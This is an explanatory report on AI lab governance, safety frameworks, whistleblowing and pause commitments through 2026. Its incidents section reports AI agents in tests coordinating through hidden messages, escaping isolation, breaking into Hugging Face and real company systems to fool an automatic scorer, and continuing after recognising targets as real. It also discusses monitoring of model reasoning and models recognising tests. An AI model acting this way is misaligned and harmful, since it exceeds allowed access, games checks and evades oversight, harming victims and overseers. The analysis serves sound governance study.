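A parent company, rather than a founder, controls Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's managers can still argue against a release, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, can replace them. Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of its shareholder votes.

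### Employees as a check

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can defeat a board, but they used that power to bring back the chief executive it had fired. This is a reason to be cautious about treating employees as a natural safety check. Staff who own shares lose money when a launch is late, as investors do, though employees are also the people most likely to know that something is wrong.

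Employees who object can resign, and a well-timed resignation can have some effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic released its next top model in November, so the resignation seems to have affected what the company advocated more than what it built.

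Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. They included both leaders of the team working on how to control more powerful future AI. OpenAI then closed that team. One of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company.

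Staff who stay can report a problem internally. Anthropic's policy lets them do so anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the choices must include a board member. The company promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These terms are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and its board can change them.

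Safety staff who raised concerns used to have little legal protection, because most American whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking and much of what worries them is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. California's SB 53 filled part of the gap in January 2026. It protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and in October 2026 a dispute broke out over contact with METR.

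### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

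Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

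OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A researcher may need to tell an evaluator things that a company's information policy forbids sharing. The company writes that policy and decides when someone has broken it, but it also has legitimate secrets and can't let each employee choose what to share. Because OpenAI hasn't explained what the three did, their former colleagues can't tell which conversations are safe. The three feared that this would stop people from speaking up, and it could, whatever OpenAI intended.

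A similar dispute arose after OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

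The three researchers addressed their October 8 letter to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model, but it's unclear whether it can do anything about a dismissal. That is a serious gap, because the committee can hardly use its power over models if the staff who understand them are afraid to talk to it.

### Has an internal body ever blocked a profitable model?

None of the best-known cases of restraint involves a board, trust or safety committee stopping a model that executives wanted to sell. Anthropic's own executives withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI's leaders slowed Astra, and the US government forced Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI's board did act against its chief executive in 2023, but it fired him rather than blocking a model, and he was reinstated.

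This doesn't prove that internal bodies are powerless. OpenAI's committee has had its present powers only since October 2025, and the trust gained its board majority gradually, so neither has had long to use its powers. A successful block might also stay secret, because companies rarely announce models they decide not to release. A board may also have an effect without voting, if executives drop a plan or add safeguards to it because they expect the board to object.

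But a board that approved everything would leave the same public record. Outsiders could tell the difference if companies published how often their committees demanded changes before a release, and what happened when executives disagreed. Braithwaite's scheme would have given at least the government some of this information.

Anthropic has at least warned its investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that lowers the share price. The warning will make it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after the company missed a revenue target.

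Internal opposition would probably stop or delay a model's release if the company's leaders were divided or already uneasy about it. A trust or committee could then tip the decision, and a delay of a few months would be a realistic request. Stopping a model that the chief executive, the founders and most of the staff all wanted to release would be much harder. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but they agreed to reinstate him less than a week later.

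## Have companies kept their safety promises?

A board or safety committee can hold executives to a promise only if it is clear enough to tell whether the company has kept it. AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, in their own safety frameworks and in joint pledges to governments. There is plenty of evidence about what these promises say and how strong they are on paper, less about whether companies have kept them, and very little about whether keeping them has prevented harm.

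### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Each company's score on each criterion comes with the quoted text behind it and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

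To check whether their criteria were too demanding, the researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best existing practice on each one. It would get 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
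| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse. Any company can appoint a senior risk officer, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure the chance of losing control of an AI system. The median score for having such an officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of. All of them scored below 25% on specifying how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without defining them. On loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

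These scores are measured against a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They checked whether a commitment was in the text, which is weak evidence that the company acts on it. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework several times since.

Researchers found that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Outsiders trying to judge compliance can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something.

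The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is broader because it grades what companies do as well as what they write. In December 2025 it gave no company more than a C+. Some of its evidence comes from the companies' own answers. OpenAI, for example, listed the government institutes and private evaluators that it had given early versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Publishing these answers puts a company on record, but the institute can't inspect the company to confirm them.

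### Did companies do what they said?

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

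The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. A company that scored zero may therefore still have protected its weights. But no regulator was checking these commitments, so outsiders had only the disclosures to judge by.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues counted only 12 companies with a published framework by the end of 2025, so at least four of the 16 original signatories still had none. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months, and took about six.

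The more important Seoul promise was to hold back any model whose risks the company couldn't keep below agreed thresholds. It is almost impossible to tell whether companies have kept this promise, because they set the thresholds themselves and few set them in terms an outsider could measure.

Safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company published one when it released a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report, and said the early version was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't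 a frontier model. Both companies justified their decisions with definitions they had chosen themselves, Google's of a release and OpenAI's of a frontier model.

By 2026, California could fine a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it said this one couldn't, and that the framework's wording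 had been ambiguous. That ambiguity was OpenAI's main defence, and vague wording protects a company under such a law.

Outsiders can't check some promises. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, said after leaving that the company had not kept its word. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman then reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders can't tell who was right because they can't see how OpenAI divided its computing power.

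Counting broken promises also makes companies that promise little look better. DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with open weights in December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the model's documentation. The company may have run tests without reporting them, and Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so it didn't break them. Anthropic, by contrast, has the highest-scoring framework, and its critics could compare its conduct with definite commitments. It has faced some of the best-documented charges of backsliding, including that it failed to define ASL-4 when it had said it would.

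### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them made contact and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI's customers lost no data.

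In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the economic damage from the attack minimal, but argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, though he also wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

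Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 and that it made the connection the next day. Seven weeks earlier, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July could have stopped the tests, but they didn't know about the messages or what they meant.

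OpenAI's response delayed its own work. It restricted access to the model most responsible and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

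Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the break-ins the company found when it reviewed its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations.

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database and several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
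- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used it to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and contacted the victims four days later. It mostly blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, which had left an internet connection open when both the staff and the models believed there was none. The misunderstanding makes these incidents less alarming than OpenAI's as evidence about the models, but they reflect almost as badly on the company's controls.

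In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure is the company's own count of cases, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents in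 the complaint include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major developer had found. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case could produce better evidence about broken promises than any scorecard, because a court can demand internal records that researchers never see.

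### Why a check before release isn't enough

The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). A policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release would not have applied to that prototype or to the research model in Anthropic's third incident, however strictly the companies followed it.

Both companies were also running these tests without some of the safeguards in their customers' versions, because a test of what a model can do at full strength is useless if a filter blocks the model's attempts. Safety frameworks depend on this kind of test. The companies were doing the dangerous-capability testing they had promised, and that testing harmed outsiders. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

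The incidents provide some rare evidence that safeguards work, because they happened where the safeguards were missing. OpenAI built a test based on the attack and found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the standard ChatGPT setup. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

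Evidence like this is unusual because a harm that a safeguard prevents normally leaves no record. If nobody ever makes a biological weapon with Claude's help, Anthropic's classifiers may have stopped someone, nobody capable may have tried, or the model may have been less useful than the company feared. Similarly, even if nobody exploited Anthropic's eleven-month gap in those safeguards, that doesn't show the safeguards were unnecessary. Nor can anyone measure how many more cyberattacks there would have been in 2026 if Mythos Preview had been on general sale from April.

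### Who checks?

Companies report on their own compliance with most of their promises. This has led to more disclosure than a cynic might expect. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that it could probably have kept quiet about, because its victims hadn't noticed them. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked serious incidents in their own records for weeks or months.

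Outside testers can find flaws that a company has missed. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the team found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using, and built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. This is about the closest thing on record to a visible case of prevented harm. However, the team found the flaws after the product was on sale, so its work led to repairs but didn't delay the launch.

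Developers usually decide whether to allow such tests and set the terms for publishing the results. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps readers decide how far to trust the report, but they can't know what METR would have written without those restrictions. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues found, so even an honest tester could miss a dangerous ability.

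After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an incident as well as test a model. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at the company. They had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts, which was so much that they had to analyse it with AI agents that were often unreliable. Their work changed the explanation of the attack, which matters for preventing another one. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

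But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the affair. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether OpenAI had followed its own policies. METR said it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to soften its criticism if it depends on developers for future access. METR's experiments used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000.

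### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

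Both companies have since made arrangements with evaluators, but the arrangements differ considerably. The details of Anthropic's come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of the details of OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
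| Who | Six METR staff, with office space and company computers | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A separate, agreed project for each organisation |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, without the company's internal messaging system |
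| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and some projects have further limits |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is fairly close to what Amodei promised, but its other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

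OpenAI's four projects are narrower. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has a team of six working for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller project than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of alignment, and can't publish its findings about models used only internally. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

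These projects are useful, but none covers the first job on Amodei's list. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Apollo also faces much tighter rules about talking to staff than an employee would. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. October's dismissals may also make staff reluctant to be the first to contact Apollo.

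Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, and Anthropic's talks took some weeks to reach their present terms. But as of early December, OpenAI has not given anyone the access Altman promised.

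METR's November reviews suggest what deeper access can achieve. In them, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research and, despite the redactions, could list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and nobody yet knows how it would treat one whose findings threatened a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five things he thinks the law should require.

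## Can one company hold back while its rivals go on?

A developer could keep every safety promise it makes and still leave the world no safer if its rivals build the models it refuses to build. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company believes it does better by carrying on. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by tens of thousands of people, that asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. No developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

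### When does stopping lower the risk?

Suppose company A's models add risk *a*, and its rivals' models add risk *b* while A carries on. If A stops, its contribution disappears and its rivals' contribution changes to *b′*. The total goes from *a + b* to *b′*, so stopping lowers the risk only if *a* > *b′ − b*, meaning that A removes more risk than its rivals add because A stopped.

The numbers in this example are invented.

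| | A continues | A stops and rivals' risk rises a little | A stops and rivals' risk rises a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk from rivals | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If *b′* is 2.5, A removes 1 by stopping and its rivals add 0.5, so stopping helps. If *b′* is 3.5, the rivals add 1.5, so stopping does harm. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real company. Adding them up is also a simplification, because two models that can help with the same weapon don't necessarily make it twice as likely.

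*b′* may well be higher than *b*, because A's customers, investors and staff may move to its rivals and its safety research may dwindle. But *b′* could also be lower. Rivals may be hurrying because A is ahead, or learning from what A releases, and a pause might persuade some of them or a government to act. If *b′* is below *b*, stopping lowers the risk however small A's own contribution was.

Stopping does harm only if the rivals add more risk than A removes. That is plausible if A is more careful than the companies that take its place. Felstead points out that each developer might believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be more careful than one another.

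A company also has a commercial reason to carry on in both invented cases. When *b′* is 2.5, stopping would make the world safer, but A would bear most of the cost and everyone else would get most of the benefit. A's executives would be more comfortable believing that *b′* is 3.5, and without measurements nobody can show that they are wrong.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the next level of safeguards in place before reaching the capabilities that required them.

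The commitment had an escape clause, which GovAI traces through the early versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened it considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers still thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause whatever its rivals did.

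On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment in Version 3.0 and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't meet the required safeguards | It pauses, unless the escape clause applies | It makes no general promise to pause |
| Starting point for future safeguards | Strict, and looser if rivals don't match them | Less strict, and tighter if rivals match them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
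| Security against theft by foreign states | Part of Anthropic's own higher safety levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Protections already in place | Required | Still required |

The change of starting point matters more because companies know little about one another's safeguards. If they knew exactly what their rivals were doing, strict and loose rules could both adjust to the same facts. When Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, the old policy required it to be strict, whereas the new one lets it stay where it is.

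Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The evidence from its tests was too ambiguous to persuade others, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in more detail. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he said that getting one careful company to stop alone had never been a main aim. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards sooner, give regulators tested practices to copy, and create more agreement about the risks.

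Karnofsky thought that a pause by one company alone would probably backfire in the conditions of early 2026. Because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, the pause would look like a false alarm. It would also help the company's rivals recruit staff and raise money. He argued that a company has more influence when it proposes a general slowdown from the front of the race than after dropping out.

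He also doubted that the race was a typical collective action problem. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't want a joint pause. If he is right, better ways of verifying a pause won't be enough, because verification reassures only companies that would like to stop.

His other argument concerned the commitment's effects inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought its models might reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore had to choose between long-shot attempts to meet the standard and small improvements that wouldn't meet it. They were also under great pressure to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to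 remove the pressure. He said that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression that it had bound itself, and he took significant responsibility for the change of policy.

Before this revision, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had already compared revisable commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He expected critics to attack the commitments' lack of rigour, and suggested asking instead how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the open questions. This is a good defence of changing a policy that doesn't work, but a weaker defence of calling the policy a commitment in the first place.

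GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They thought the old promise had made it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A company that admits in a report that the risk is too high, but releases the model anyway, won't cause the same alarm. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. On balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and they valued the new risk reports. They added that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

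The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is therefore only partly right. The company is not known to have gone ahead when its policy required a pause, and the policy had always allowed for revision. But people had relied on the pause commitment to hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. The company also left the stronger reading of the commitment uncorrected for over two years while it benefited from a reputation for caution. GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's reasons but understands why some people now trust the company's other commitments less.

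### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic's main argument for staying in the race is that a careful leader makes its rivals more careful, which it calls a "race to the top". In the terms of the test above, the claim is that *b* is lower if Anthropic continues than if it stops.

Amodei describes one way this works in his second essay on pacing. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, which would raise *b*.

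There is good evidence that some practices have spread, including safety frameworks and filters against biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since governments were also pressing for frameworks, including at the Seoul summit. The copied frameworks also vary in quality, judging by SaferAI's scores.

Companies also influence each other in other directions. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published years of data on how well its models had learned to predict text. Companies normally keep such data secret, but twelve days later Anthropic published its own.

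OpenAI and Anthropic have also both weakened their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment ten months later. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Even if they did, it would be hard to confirm, because a company with several reasons to loosen a rule needn't say which one mattered.

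The practices that have spread most clearly are publishing a framework, filtering dangerous requests and disclosing more, all of which are fairly easy to adopt. No company has copied a promise to stop regardless of its rivals, and the company best known for such a promise has withdrawn it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei argued in June 2025 that rivals had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's, but that their incentives might change as models became more powerful, so the law might have to require disclosure.

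In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. If even the best safety practice is still far from adequate, as he believes, then improving it is not worth a race to superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example to some extent from second place.

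### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little point in pausing alone because, as Felstead quotes it, that "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do.

Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. He had previously called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

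Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. He believes that current models are a "gold mine" for this research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This changes the test above. A slowdown can also make later models safer, so its value depends on what researchers do with the time as well as on how much rivals catch up.

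His plan had three steps. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик*, a Bulgarian news report, lists the possible international agreements from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on clearly dangerous uses of AI
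2. joint testing of models before release
3. a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI
4. a general slowdown or pause, which Amodei thought unlikely soon because countries could cheat

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support, but they didn't all mean the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't address Amodei's main worry, which is what companies do with powerful models internally. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented.

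Both governments were hostile to the plan. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to keep American export controls on China while asking it to cooperate. The two governments did make some progress on a smaller matter, and by November Amodei was praising the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

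### What the companies did alone

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to focus on safety. It said the suspension put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a company slowing down alone can't know whether others are slowing down too.

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. And it adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models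 more capable, though safety work is exempt.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The commentary accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already listed it as a business risk in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that mattered for current sales arrived on time.

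Six weeks may still be a real sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. But the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Some funds had to buy shares that day because a stock index was adding the company, so the rise suggests that investors weren't very worried by the delay, but doesn't show that they liked it.

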